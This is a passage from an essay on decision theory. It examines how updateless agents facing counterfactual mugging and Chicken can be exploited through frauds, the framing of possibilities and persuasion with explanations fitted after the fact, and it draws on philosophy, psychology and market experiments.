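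An updateless agent can use all this evidence without revising its prior, because "pay those who pass the check and refuse the rest" is a policy that scores well under the original prior. Unlike Nomega, a fraud asks for payment, so the agent can refuse the fraud and still pay Omega.

### Naming a bigger prize

A fraud will never have to hand over the prize, so it can promise any amount. If the prize is R dollars, the agent should pay when g is above 200/(R + 100). This threshold is about 2% for a $10,000 prize and about 0.02% for a $1 million prize. An agent that is 99% sure it is dealing with a fraud turns down the $10,000 offer. If the fraud returns and offers $1 million, the agent pays, even if it is now 99.9% sure.

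*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* examines the same weakness in a puzzle by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A mugger asks an agent how likely he is to honour any deal he offers, and the agent says one in a quadrillion. The mugger then asks for $20 now in exchange for $100 quadrillion tomorrow. By the agent's own figures that offer is worth $100, so the agent hands over the $20. If the mugger doesn't pay, he will have broken his promise by tomorrow evening. But someone who falsely claims that they would have paid if their coin had landed heads owes nothing after it lands tails, so no later event will expose the lie.

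According to the essay, an agent can keep refusing only if its belief in the offer falls at least as fast as the sum on offer rises. If it falls more slowly, the mugger can raise the sum until the agent accepts. In the counterfactual case, an agent that puts g at 1% for a $10,000 prize would have to put it at 0.01% or less for $1 million. The chance of the prize is then worth at most about $50, however large the prize, so the agent refuses to pay $100 for it.

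If belief falls faster than the promised sum rises, the mugger can split his demand. He asks for a penny, promises a correspondingly small reward, and says he will return another 1,999 times. The agent believes each small promise and ends up paying the $20 it would have refused to pay at once. The essay therefore favours belief that falls in exact inverse proportion to the sum, while admitting that this is odd too, because it makes every promise worth the same, whatever the sum.

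An agent that adopts the proportional rule to keep its $100 is choosing its prior to get the result it wants. A better reason is that fewer people can give away $1 million than $10,000, while anybody can claim to be able to. This supports lowering g as the prize grows, but doesn't show that g should fall exactly in proportion.

### The same coin every week

A fraud may prefer to ask for money repeatedly, like the Omega in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that returns every week about the same coin toss. An updateless agent that pays once will pay every week forever, since each extra week raises the possible gain and the cost in the same proportion. Demski expects many readers to feel by the hundredth week that they are giving money away for the sake of a world that never existed.

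The policy is worth $4,950 a week ex ante if Omega is honest, but misjudging g once costs the agent $5,200 a year if Omega is a fraud. The fraud also spends less per demand. If the agent decides once for the whole year, a fraud who spends $5 inventing the story breaks even when the agent has a 5/5,200 (about 0.1%) chance of paying, instead of 5%.

Using the same toss also makes a fraud harder to catch. If the claimant used a new coin each week, the agent could stop paying anyone whose first ten coins all landed tails. It would almost never drop a genuine claimant that way, and a fraud would get at most $1,000. With only one coin, a fraud and a genuine claimant whose coin landed tails both make the same demand every week.

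If the weekly demand depends on a digit of π instead of a coin, a claimant can't lie about the result, because anyone can calculate the digit. But a dishonest claimant can look up the digits first and pick one that makes the agent lose. A commenter on the essay would stay updateless about physical events such as coin tosses but learn from experience about mathematics, and so would presumably stop paying for the digit eventually.

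Demski considers a rule called Eventual Learning, under which the agent judges policies by the beliefs it held at an earlier date that keeps moving forward. If the lag is ten weeks, the agent would pay $1,000 and then stop. An honest Omega would foresee this and, on heads, pay for only ten weeks. A fraud could keep collecting by announcing a new toss every ten weeks, though five reports of tails in a year might look suspicious. Demski doesn't endorse the rule outright. An imagined critic in the essay objects that an agent following it would want to turn itself into one that never updates, and Demski answers that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would choose to stay as it is either.

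### A bargain between heads and tails

Demski also has a toy argument for paying only some of the time, based on a suggestion by Scott Garrabrant and a forum user called Diffractor. Instead of maximising expected utility by a fixed prior, the agent imagines its possible selves bargaining over the policy. Suppose you have $500 and Omega will visit five times about one toss. If you pay k times, you end up with 500 + 10,000k dollars if the coin landed heads and 500 − 100k if it landed tails. Demski picks the k that gives the largest product of the two:

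| Payments | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 20,500 | 300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 30,500 | 200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 40,500 | 100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 50,500 | 0 | 0 |

The arithmetic is right, and two payments narrowly beat three. An agent that maximised expected dollars at even odds would pay all five times.

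Multiplying the two amounts comes from the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of each side's gains over having no agreement. It gives the two selves equal say, and Demski assumes that each would end up with $0 without an agreement. The $0 assumption is hard to defend, because the self who saw tails can refuse to pay and keep $500. If we assume instead that each would end up with $500, every payment leaves that self worse off than having no agreement, so the bargain is never to pay. If we assume $300 for each, the bargain is to pay once. An agent that wants to keep its money can therefore choose whichever no-agreement amount suits it.

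Demski recognises that in a single mugging, the self who benefits has nothing to offer the self who pays, so the two have no reason to bargain. Demski asks readers to suppose, vaguely, that the payments are part of some larger deal between possible selves, and calls the whole analysis hand-wavy.

Demski suggests that this kind of bargaining might weight the two sides of a fair coin unequally. If you value every dollar equally, the only prior under which paying twice is optimal gives heads a probability of 1/101, and under that prior all six policies tie. But an ordinary updateless agent with even odds would also pay twice if each extra dollar mattered less to it the richer it was, because maximising the product is the same as maximising the average logarithm of wealth at those odds.

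One advantage of the product rule is that a fraud gains nothing by promising millions, because the agent makes two payments for any prize above $250. But the fraud can gain by starting again. After collecting $200, it announces a new coin and five more visits, and the agent repeats the calculation with its remaining $300. The agent pays once more, then once again after a third coin, and refuses only when it has $100 left. By then the fraud has collected $400 of the original $500.

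### Parties that never appear

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that beings who never contact an agent could influence it through its prior. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restates the argument. A simplicity-based prior favours short programs, however slowly they run. Some short programs simulate whole universes, where intelligent beings may evolve. If these beings work out that somebody elsewhere uses such a prior, they could try to make their program's output match what that person observes. Their program would gain weight by predicting well, and they could then distort its predictions before an important decision.

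The influence of beings with different aims might cancel out, but Xu answers that one simple universe could outweigh the rest. nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument*, objects that no program can compute this prior, so the beings couldn't tell how to steer it. Practical approximations would favour fast programs, and programs that simulate universes are slow. A commenter replied that rough knowledge may be enough, since an expert can manipulate a government without simulating it.

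In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) no longer finds the argument obviously flawed, but thinks it depends on a lot being true. It needs a simple universe whose inhabitants evolve fairly early, have enormous computing power and care greatly about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice.

One reader suggested that an agent could remove the incentive by refusing to do what such beings want, much as an agent that rarely pays deters frauds. Another replied that the agent couldn't tell which beliefs to resist, because the ones these beings had influenced would look to it like any other beliefs about the world.

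## How do the listing and wording of possibilities move the prior?

An opponent who makes an agent aware of a new possibility still needs the agent to give it enough weight. In the game of Chicken, Alice gives way only if she decides that crazy predictors, which dare whatever her policy is, should have had a prior probability above 1/10. She can't tell from the dare whether the right prior is 1% or 50%. She needs a rule for choosing it, and several of the obvious rules give answers that depend on how somebody has listed and worded the possibilities.

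### The share that reverse Bayesianism leaves open

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposed the best-known rule for awareness growth. When the agent thinks of a new possibility, it reduces the probabilities of all the old ones by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. If the new possibility gets probability δ, an old one with probability p ends up with (1 − δ)p. The name fits because an agent that later rules out the new possibility by ordinary conditionalization returns to its old prior.

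Suppose you think tonight's film is twice as likely to be in German as in French, and then realise that it might be in Italian. Reverse Bayesianism requires you to keep the two-to-one ratio, so it allows both 60% German, 30% French and 10% Italian, and 20%, 10% and 70%. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) quotes Karni and Vierø's acknowledgement that their theory "does not predict the probability of the new events". The rule constrains Alice even less, because her old list had only normal predictors on it. With no ratios to preserve, she can choose any p between 0 and 1.

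To complete the rule, Chakravarty and colleagues add the assumption that the results of different acts are statistically independent. Suppose an energy company believes that importing liquefied gas has a 1% chance of causing a fire and that fracking can't contaminate groundwater. It then discovers that fracking can, with a probability of 10%. Independence gives a 0.1% chance of both accidents, 9.9% of contamination alone, 0.9% of fire alone and 89.1% of neither. The company needs the 10% to work out the rest, and Chakravarty and colleagues assume that it learns this figure along with the discovery. But someone who has just thought of crazy predictors doesn't learn how common they are.

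Alice could instead have reserved some probability in advance for things she hadn't thought of. *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) gives the example of an urn from which you expect to draw a red ball with probability 1/2, a blue one with probability 1/4, and one of some new colour with probability 1/4. When a green ball turns up, green's probability comes out of the last quarter, while red and blue keep theirs. A reserve like this limits what an opponent can achieve. If Alice sets aside 5% for surprises, and any probability she gives to crazy predictors has to come out of that 5%, then that probability stays below 1/10 and she goes on daring.

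The difficulty is choosing the 5%. De Canson reports in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that many philosophers think there is no principled way to do it. Wesley Salmon thought that nobody could reliably estimate the probability of such a catch-all, because it includes every hypothesis not yet formulated. De Canson denies that this is a good reason to leave the catch-all out, and argues that an agent whose awareness grows is learning to tell apart possibilities it had lumped together, so they were in its prior all along. That may well be the better picture of awareness growth, but it doesn't tell Alice how much probability to reserve. An opponent can also argue that her surprise proves she reserved too little.

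### Must the old ratios hold?

Reverse Bayesianism requires that a new possibility leave the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones unchanged. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that rational agents needn't always obey this rule. In one of their examples, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she had told you she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which you hadn't thought of. An affair now looks less likely compared with their simply being warm friends, so the ratio between two old possibilities has changed without your being irrational.

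The prior can also move when an agent only draws finer distinctions. You are wondering whether the film will be a thriller or a comedy, and it occurs to you that the language could be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose something easy. You also associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now looks more likely.

A defender of the rule could split this into two steps, in which you first become aware of the language level, with the old ratios intact, and then learn something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step artificial, because nothing happens to you that would justify it. On either account, the opponent can mention the right thing and change the odds between possibilities that the agent already had in mind, even if the new one gets little weight itself. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) also extend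 the original model so that a discovery can rule out some old possibilities completely.

Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be defensible in narrower settings, such as a choice between mutually exclusive scientific theories. A study by Becker and colleagues, cited by Chakravarty and colleagues, also provides some experimental support for it.

Even in simple cases, though, somebody has to decide which of the old ratios between probabilities to keep. Pettigrew retells an example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You are staying with your friend Bob, who is a tenant, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give a probability of 1/2 to the landlord and 1/2 to Bob, so the probability that a tenant is singing is also 1/2. Then it occurs to you that there may be a second tenant. If you have to keep every old ratio, the singer must still be as likely to be Bob as to be a tenant,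 so the second tenant gets a probability of 0.

That can't be right, so you have to give up one of the ratios. If you keep the landlord as likely as the tenants combined and split the tenants' half equally between them, the landlord stays at 1/2. If you keep the landlord as likely as Bob and give the second tenant the same probability, the landlord drops to 1/3. Anyone who wants you to blame the landlord for the singing would prefer the first method.

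### Dropping one prior for another

Schipper describes how becoming aware of something can lead an agent to drop its prior altogether. The agent has several candidate priors and acts on the one it is most confident in. If it is 90% confident in a prior that gives an event even odds, and 10% confident in one that makes the event twice as likely as not, it acts on the first.

The agent then becomes aware of another feature of the world, so it has to extend both candidate priors to cover that feature. It sees ten ways to extend the first prior and divides that prior's 90% evenly among them, so each gets 9%. It sees only one way to extend the second, which keeps its 10%. The extended second prior is now the most probable candidate, so the agent switches to it. The agent now thinks the event is twice as likely to happen as not, although it has learned nothing about the event.

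The initial doubt can be arbitrarily small. If the agent is 99.9% confident in the first prior and sees a thousand equally likely ways to extend it, each way gets 0.0999%, and the second prior ranks highest, at 0.1%. Schipper suggests that some agents may be right to reconsider their priors like this, for example after an experience that transforms how they see the world. If the old list of possibilities was badly incomplete, it isn't obvious why an agent should trust the ratios it based on that list.

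That is a fair reason to lose confidence in a prior, but the switch in the example comes from how many ways the agent sees to extend each candidate and from its habit of acting on a single one. An agent that uses Meacham's second formula averages over the candidates instead. It gives the event a probability of about 52% both before and after, because the ten extensions still add up to 90%.

In Chicken, Alice's choice can depend on whether she averages the candidate priors or acts on the likeliest one. Suppose she is 90% confident in a prior that gives crazy predictors 5%, and 10% confident in one that gives them 20%. If she averages, p is 6.5% and she dares, however many versions of the first prior she can think of. If she acts on the likeliest candidate, an opponent can make her swerve by showing her ten ways of extending the first prior. If these share the 90% equally, each gets 9%, so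 she picks the second prior.

### Dividing a possibility in two

If Alice has no candidate priors, she may fall back on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every possibility on a list when there is no reason to favour any of them. Suppose her list has nine types of normal predictor and one crazy type. Then p is 1/10, and always daring and swerving when dared are both worth −1, so she is indifferent between them.

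Somebody now points out that crazy predictors come in two types, those that enjoy crashing and those committed to a principle of fairness she has never heard of. Her list now has eleven entries, two of them crazy, so p rises to 2/11 and she swerves, although she has learned nothing about how common crazy predictors are. Someone who wants her to dare can lower p by splitting a normal type in two.

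| Normal types on the list | Crazy types on the list | p | Value of always daring | What Alice does when dared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 10% | −1.00 | Either |
| 9 | 2 | 18.2% | −1.82 | Swerves |
| 10 | 1 | 9.1% | −0.91 | Dares |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | −5.00 | Swerves |

The last row is the even split that Macé and colleagues used for illustration, and it depends on listing only one type of each.

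Reverse Bayesianism would stop this trick if Alice already had a prior. The two varieties of the crazy type would share its probability of 1/10, and the normal types would keep their 9/10. But an agent reconstructing a prior has no earlier weights to preserve, and Pettigrew argues that even an agent with earlier weights may reasonably abandon them. In Pettigrew's example, you know nothing about Jan's politics and give 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative. You then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might now give 1/4 to each of the four positions, because you would have done so at the start if you had known about them all. This raises the probability that Jan is a liberal from 1/3 to 1/2.

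This is how an open-minded agent reasons when it asks what its prior should have been. Pettigrew thinks such reasoning can be rational, and for somebody with no other information it may be. It also gives power to whoever draws up the categories. Someone could object that the two kinds of liberal are only subcategories and should share a single probability of one third. Pettigrew replies that the usual hierarchy of political labels is a poor guide to how many people hold each view, partly because people can benefit politically from getting their own position recognised as one of the main ones.

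### How people respond to lists and wording

People's estimates shift in much the same way. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. "Death due to an accident" includes traffic accidents, drowning and electrocution, but people tend to judge it more probable if the question names them. Tversky and Koehler call naming the cases "unpacking", and they found that unpacking a hypothesis raises its judged probability and unpacking the alternatives lowers it. So an opponent could make crazy predictors look more likely by naming several kinds of them, and Alice's friends could make them look less likely by naming several kinds of normal ones.

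When people judged the probabilities of three or more possibilities separately, their estimates added up to more than 100%. The excess was smaller when they estimated frequencies instead, so Alice might do slightly better by asking how many drivers in a thousand are crazy.

The wording of a question can also suggest a list without spelling one out. If you ask people how likely Sunday is to be hotter than every other day next week, they tend to think of two outcomes, that it will be or that it won't. If you ask how likely it is that the week's hottest day will be Sunday, they tend to think of seven. Fox and Rottenstreich reported in 2003 that the first wording pulled answers towards 1/2 and the second towards 1/7. Psychologists call this partition dependence. Across three such questions, 49% of answers to the second kind of wording matched the equal share exactly, compared with 19% for the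 first kind.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of these experiments with 603 Americans recruited online. They count the replication as mostly successful, though the effects were weaker than in the originals. The median estimate for Sunday was about 24% with the two-outcome wording and 15% with the seven-outcome wording. The wording mattered even when people had relevant information. After reading part of a recommendation letter, they gave a candidate a median 70% chance of a job offer if the question suggested two outcomes, and 50% if it suggested a field of ten. A longer list can also raise estimates. In another question, the longer list pointed to 5/7 instead of 1/2, and the average estimate rose from 57% to 67%.

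The effect on people's choices is less certain. In the original study, 23% of participants chose a gamble when its wording suggested a probability of 1/2, and 11% chose it when the wording suggested a much smaller one. Ding and Feldman found 21% and 24%, respectively, with no detectable difference. The original experimenters paid some participants according to their choices and Ding and Feldman didn't, so the two tests aren't quite the same. The effect on choices matters in Chicken because Alice's opponent needs her to swerve, and getting her to state a higher p isn't enough.

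### Do expertise and money help?

Knowledge of the subject reduces partition dependence but doesn't remove it. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) reports five studies in which people's estimates were biased towards equal probabilities for whatever events the question listed. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from equal probabilities and adjust too little for what they know. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but top experts in decision analysis, whose work includes helping others state their probabilities, showed it too.

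*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* models people as starting with an even prior over the alternatives they consider, then combining it with a limited mental sample of cases. In a simple version, each alternative on the list starts with one imaginary case. Suppose Alice can recall 20 drivers, one of them crazy. If her list has two entries, normal and crazy, her estimate is (1 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 9%, and she dares. If it has one normal entry and two crazy ones, her estimate is (1 + 2)/(20 + 3), or about 13%, and she swerves. If she can recall 200 drivers, ten of them crazy, the two lists give 5.4% and 5.9%, and she dares either way. An agent that has only just thought of crazy predictors has no cases of them to recall, so its estimate depends entirely on the list.

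Probabilities still depend on how the possibilities are listed when people give a range instead of a single figure. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found this in two studies in which untrained people stated a lower and an upper probability. Careful questionnaire design also has limits. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) found that people's answers still depended on the reference points the questions supplied, and proposed correcting the answers afterwards with a statistical model.

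Markets might do better, since traders with accurate beliefs can profit from those without. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (Sonnemann et al., 2013) tested this in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price works as a probability. The researchers divided the possible values of each quantity into four intervals. One group of traders saw the two lowest intervals merged, and another saw the two highest merged.

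In a market on the temperature in Münster, described in a summary by The Journalist's Resource, traders who saw the top two intervals separately priced 20 to 23.9°C at 0.354 and 24°C or more at 0.496, a total of 0.85. Traders who saw them merged priced 20°C or more at 0.707. Across the whole experiment, which had 192 participants, the prices of the separate intervals added up to more than the merged price, by an average of 0.267 for financial events, 0.229 for sports and 0.149 for weather.

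Somebody with access to both temperature markets could have bought the merged contract at 0.707, sold the two separate ones for a total of 0.85 and kept the difference whatever the temperature turned out to be. But each group traded only its own version, and competition between traders can't easily correct a list they all share.

The other evidence comes from longer and larger markets. In a game lasting several weeks, 456 people bet on basketball and football results. The median participant's probabilities for the separate intervals added up to more than the probability for the merged interval, by 0.20 in basketball and 0.15 in football. Another 153 markets dealt in economic statistics, and their traders, according to Caltech, included well-informed people at major financial institutions. Prices in these markets predicted the statistics adequately but leaned towards equal probabilities. In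 records of 6.3 million racehorse starts, bettors overrated long shots more when fewer horses were running, as they would if they began by giving every horse an equal chance.

The economic markets and the races weren't experiments, so something else could explain either result. Sonnemann and colleagues argue that no single alternative explains all four results. At the least, money at stake isn't enough to protect an agent from a misleading list.

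### Speakers who choose what to mention

In a dispute or a sale, the list of possibilities often comes from someone who stands to gain from it. Economists model this as a game between an informed speaker and a listener who is unaware of some contingencies. The speaker decides which of them to mention. The listener forms a belief about those she has just learned of, and then acts. Erkut Ozbay analysed such games in 2007, and Emel Filiz-Ozbay applied the idea to insurance in 2012. In Filiz-Ozbay's model, the insurer knows of more contingencies than the customer, and in some equilibria it deliberately leaves some out of the contract.

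To illustrate the insurer's incentives, suppose a homeowner knows that a fire has a 1% probability and would cost her $100,000. A flood has a 2% probability and would cost the same, but she has never thought of floods. She will pay up to 1.5 times what she expects a policy to pay out. If she hears about floods, she will accept only a policy that covers both risks.

If the insurer keeps quiet, it can sell her fire cover for $1,500. Claims cost it $1,000 on average, so it makes $500. If it mentions floods and she gives them a probability q, she will pay up to

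1.5 × (1,000 + 100,000q)

for full cover, which costs the insurer $3,000. That brings in more than $500 of profit only if q is above about 1.33%. Otherwise the insurer says nothing, and she remains uninsured against the larger of her two risks.

Now suppose that two insurers compete and both know about floods. They undercut each other until fire cover costs $1,000 and neither makes a profit. If q is above 1%, the customer would pay more than $3,000 for full cover, so either insurer can then gain by mentioning floods.

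| Probability she would give floods | One insurer | Two competing insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | Keeps quiet | Keep quiet |
| Between 1% and 1.33% | Keeps quiet | Mention floods |
| Above 1.33% | Mentions floods | Mention floods |

Filiz-Ozbay likewise found that competition among equally aware insurers makes the customer more aware. But this happens only if an insurer can win business by mentioning a risk. If a homeowner would dismiss the risk of floods, no insurer tells her about it, even though she is the one who most underestimates it.

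What the speaker discloses therefore depends on how much weight the listener will give it, which reverse Bayesianism leaves open. Both models narrow the range by requiring the listener's new belief to make sense of the speaker's decision to speak. If the insurer offers full cover for $10,000, the homeowner can assume that it doesn't expect to lose money, so q can't be more than 9%. This excludes the most extreme beliefs but still allows 6%, at which she would pay up to $10,500 for cover that costs the insurer $3,000. By asking a higher price, the insurer allows her to believe that floods are more likely. Had it asked for $3,200, the same reasoning would have capped q at 2.2%.

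In Chicken, this way of reasoning can directly help the opponent. Suppose a normal predictor makes a small effort to mention crazy drivers before it moves. It gains only if Alice's p ends up above 1/10. If she looks for a belief that would have made the remark worth the effort, she will settle on a p above 1/10 and swerve. She also needs to consider that the predictor may have made the remark because it foresaw this reasoning.

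A second speaker with different interests could help Alice. In the earlier example of selective disclosure, someone who had bet that she would dare would have a reason to warn her that the onlooker will demand concessions if she swerves. But if only the predictor and the onlooker know about these demands, neither has any reason to tell her, because both gain when she swerves.

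## Can an agent resist an explanation made to fit what happened?

Lists and wording would matter less if an agent could judge each candidate prior by how well it predicted what happened next. Scientists compare theories in much the same way. But an agent that reconstructs its prior late already knows what happened, and so does anyone who wants to suggest a prior to it.

### Changing priors after a surprise

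Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, describes an agent that reconsiders its prior only when something surprises it. Like the agent in Schipper's example, it acts on whichever of its candidate priors has the most weight. If that prior gave the latest news a probability above some threshold, the agent conditionalizes as usual. Otherwise, it suspects that it has been using the wrong prior. It multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to the news, switches to the candidate with the highest result and conditionalizes it on the news.

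Suppose an investor gives 80% weight to a prior under which a market crash has a 1% probability, and 20% weight to a prior under which it has a 20% probability. She starts with the first prior. If a crash happens, she reconsiders, because 1% is below her threshold of 5%. The first prior scores 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 and the second scores 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so she switches to the second. With a threshold of 0, she would have kept the first and treated the crash as bad luck.

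An agent that switches priors can abandon plans it made for the event that occurs. Ortoleva proves that such an agent always keeps to its plans for events it thought possible only if its threshold is in effect 0. In *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, Weinstein (2010) finds that the agent loses little if switches are rare, because it is then exposed only to small Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. This is less reassuring if an opponent can surprise the agent at will. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) shows that some non-Bayesian ways of updating can do better than Bayesian updating if all the agent's models are wrong.

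Omega's coin landing tails wouldn't surprise the investor, since a fair coin has a 1/2 probability of doing so. Even if it did, the hypothesis "tails was certain" gives tails only twice the probability that "the coin was fair" does, so it would end up more probable only if its prior was more than half that of "the coin was fair".

However, an opponent can make a result surprising by describing it in more detail. If a fair coin lands heads five times in ten tosses, that total had a probability of about 25%, but the exact sequence had a probability of about 0.1%. An agent with a 5% threshold keeps its prior if it hears only the total, but reconsiders if it hears the whole sequence. It may well choose the fair coin again, unless a rival hypothesis with enough weight fits the sequence better.

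The weights restrain this rule. Ortoleva points out that if an agent gave equal weight to every possible prior, all the priors that had given the news probability one would tie for first place. The agent could then pick any of them, and the model would be compatible with almost any behaviour.

### Two readings of the same facts

If an agent favours explanations that fit the facts, a counterparty can exploit it by supplying one. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, analyse a persuader and a listener who know the same facts. The listener has a prior over the possible states of the world and a default reading of the facts, which specifies how probable they were in each state. The persuader then proposes another reading, chosen after seeing the facts. If it makes the facts at least as probable as the default does, averaged over the prior, the listener adopts it and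 uses it to update the prior.

People can believe a false explanation over the true one because it fits what happened better. In one of their examples, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. In truth, all five had the same chance of success. An investor who assumes this, and who starts out thinking every value of that chance equally likely, gives the next company a 57% chance. A persuader then says that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies help predict the next one. The record has a probability of 1.7% under the true explanation and 8.3% under the persuader's, so the investor believes the persuader and raises the estimate to 80%.

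There is a limit to what a persuader can achieve. No state's new probability can exceed its prior probability divided by the probability that the default reading gave to the facts. To see why, write P for the state's prior probability, L for the probability that the new reading gives to the facts if that state is the true one, and F for the probability that it gives to the facts overall. By Bayes' rule,

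new probability = P × L / F

L can't be more than 1. F can't be less than D, the probability of the facts under the default, because otherwise the listener would have kept the default. So the new probability is at most P/D. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also show that if the listener will consider every possible reading, the persuader can produce any set of beliefs in which no state's probability exceeds its limit.

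They illustrate this with Pat, who thinks that 20% of investment funds are good and will buy into one only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. A broker is selling a fund that had high returns last year. On Pat's default reading, 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have high returns in a given year. This gives high returns a probability of 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 35% and makes the fund 43% likely to be good, so Pat doesn't buy.

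The limit is 20/35, or about 57%. The broker reaches it by saying that good funds always have high returns and bad ones have them 18.75% of the time. This also gives high returns a probability of 35%, and in the model Pat accepts the persuader's explanation when there is a tie, so he buys. If the broker claimed that only good funds ever have high returns, the fund would have to be good, but high returns would have had a probability of only 20%, so Pat would reject the claim. If Pat thought that only 10% of funds were good, the limit would be 10/30, or about 33%, and no explanation could make him buy.

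The same limit applies to a stranger who says he would have paid $10,000 on heads. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance he is genuine, and paying is worthwhile only above 2%. The agent knows he has been making such offers in town for three years, but by default it reads nothing into this, because it thinks 30% of genuine claimants and 30% of frauds would last that long. The stranger replies that genuine claimants always last and frauds usually get chased out. This explanation can raise the agent's estimate to 1/30, or about 3.3%, so the agent pays him. If the default reading was right, paying people with his record loses $49.50 on average.

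### When the prior itself can move

The stranger's case fits the model well because the agent already had a prior about him, and only the meaning of his record was in dispute. Someone reconstructing a prior for Omega's coin doesn't already have one. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model keeps the prior over states fixed and changes only how the data are interpreted, whereas a reconstruction can change the prior too. They note that a persuader who could propose both the prior and the interpretation could produce any belief in a listener willing to consider anything. The limit would then give the agent no protection.

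Fit also has opposite effects depending on whether the prior is fixed or chosen. If the prior is fixed, an interpretation that fits perfectly makes the facts certain in every state, so they are not evidence for any state and the listener's beliefs don't change. Schwartzstein and Sunderam therefore expect competing persuaders to cancel out the evidence, since each has to fit the facts better than the other. If the evidence in a trial is completely open to interpretation and both lawyers are skilled, the jury reaches the verdict it would have reached without the evidence. That might suit an updateless agent, which wants to judge policies by its prior. But if the agent chooses its prior by fit, the best-fitting prior is one that made the actual outcome certain, which puts the agent as far as possible from the ex ante view.

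When the coin lands tails in counterfactual mugging, the hypothesis that it was always going to land tails fits twice as well as the hypothesis that it was fair, because the first gives tails a probability of 1 and the second gives it 1/2. An agent that simply picks the best-fitting prior sets the probability of heads at 0, values the policy of paying at −$100 and refuses. If the coin had landed heads, the agent would have decided that heads was certain. It therefore does as badly in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma as an agent that deliberately re-picks its prior to keep its money. It doesn't need a selfish motive, because its rule moves the prior towards whatever happened.

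An agent that averages its candidate priors is harder to manipulate. Suppose it starts with equal weight on a fair coin and on certain tails, and wrongly updates those weights after the coin lands tails. The weights become 1/3 and 2/3, so its reconstructed probability of heads is 1/6. The agent still pays, because 1/6 is far above the threshold of 1/101.

A more detailed story can change that. Suppose the coin came to rest on one of 100 floor tiles, each equally likely. Someone says that it was always going to land tails on that exact tile. A fair coin had a 1/200 chance of producing this result, so the result is 200 times more likely under the story. Suppose the agent initially gives the story and the fair coin equal weight. The probability that the coin was fair then falls to 1/201, the probability of heads falls to about 0.25%, and the agent refuses.

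The mistake is to give the story as much initial weight as the fair coin. The same person could have told 200 such stories, one for each combination of tile and side. If these stories share half the initial weight equally, each has 1/400. The story that matches the result then scores 1/400 × 1, and the fair coin scores 1/2 × 1/200, which is the same. The stories as a group predicted the result no better than the fair coin did.

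The listeners in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model don't make this correction. They judge the story they hear and ignore the others the persuader could have told. That may be realistic, since even social scientists have only recently begun to register their hypotheses before collecting data. Making the persuader speak before the toss doesn't protect the listener if the persuader can tell more than one story. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina studies a persuader who offers several stories without knowing what the listener will see, and a listener who later adopts whichever fits best. Before Omega's toss, such a persuader could offer both "certain heads" and "certain tails".

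Requiring a new explanation to fit the record better by a larger margin helps only a little. In Ko's *Persuasion in the Long Run* (2025), listeners switch to a rival explanation only if it fits the record better than their current one by more than a set factor. If that factor is 3, an agent would ignore "it was always going to be tails" but could still fall for the story about the tile.

Later evidence can sometimes discredit an explanation made to fit what happened. In his business book *Good to Great*, Jim Collins picked out 11 companies with 15 years of exceptional share prices and explained what had made them great. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that the 30 years of data Collins studied were 8 times as likely if the companies had changed at the start of those 15 years as if their average return had been constant. Over nearly 20 more years, the companies did slightly worse than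 the market. With those years included, the data were 25% less likely if the companies had changed than if their average return had been constant. But Omega tosses its coin only once, so no later result can count against the claim that it was bound to land tails.

### Who gains from the drift?

After tails, the agent saves $100 by deciding that tails was certain, but because it refuses to pay, it would have got nothing from Omega on heads. The person asking for the $100 doesn't get it either. A fraud who wants the money needs the agent to believe that heads could have happened, so he will argue that the coin was fair. The claim that tails was inevitable is more likely to come from the agent itself or from somebody who shares its savings, such as an heir.

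The agent also can't be defrauded in this way, because it never pays anyone on the basis of what would have happened. If fewer than about 2% of claimants are genuine, refusing them all is the right policy, although the agent has adopted it for a bad reason.

In Chicken, the drift helps the opponent. Suppose Alice plans to always dare, and then the predictor dares. She asks which prior would have made this likely. If she assumes that she would have kept to her plan, only a crazy predictor would have dared, so under the best-fitting prior the predictor is certain to be crazy. She should swerve under that prior, so she does. A normal predictor foresees that she will swerve, and therefore dares.

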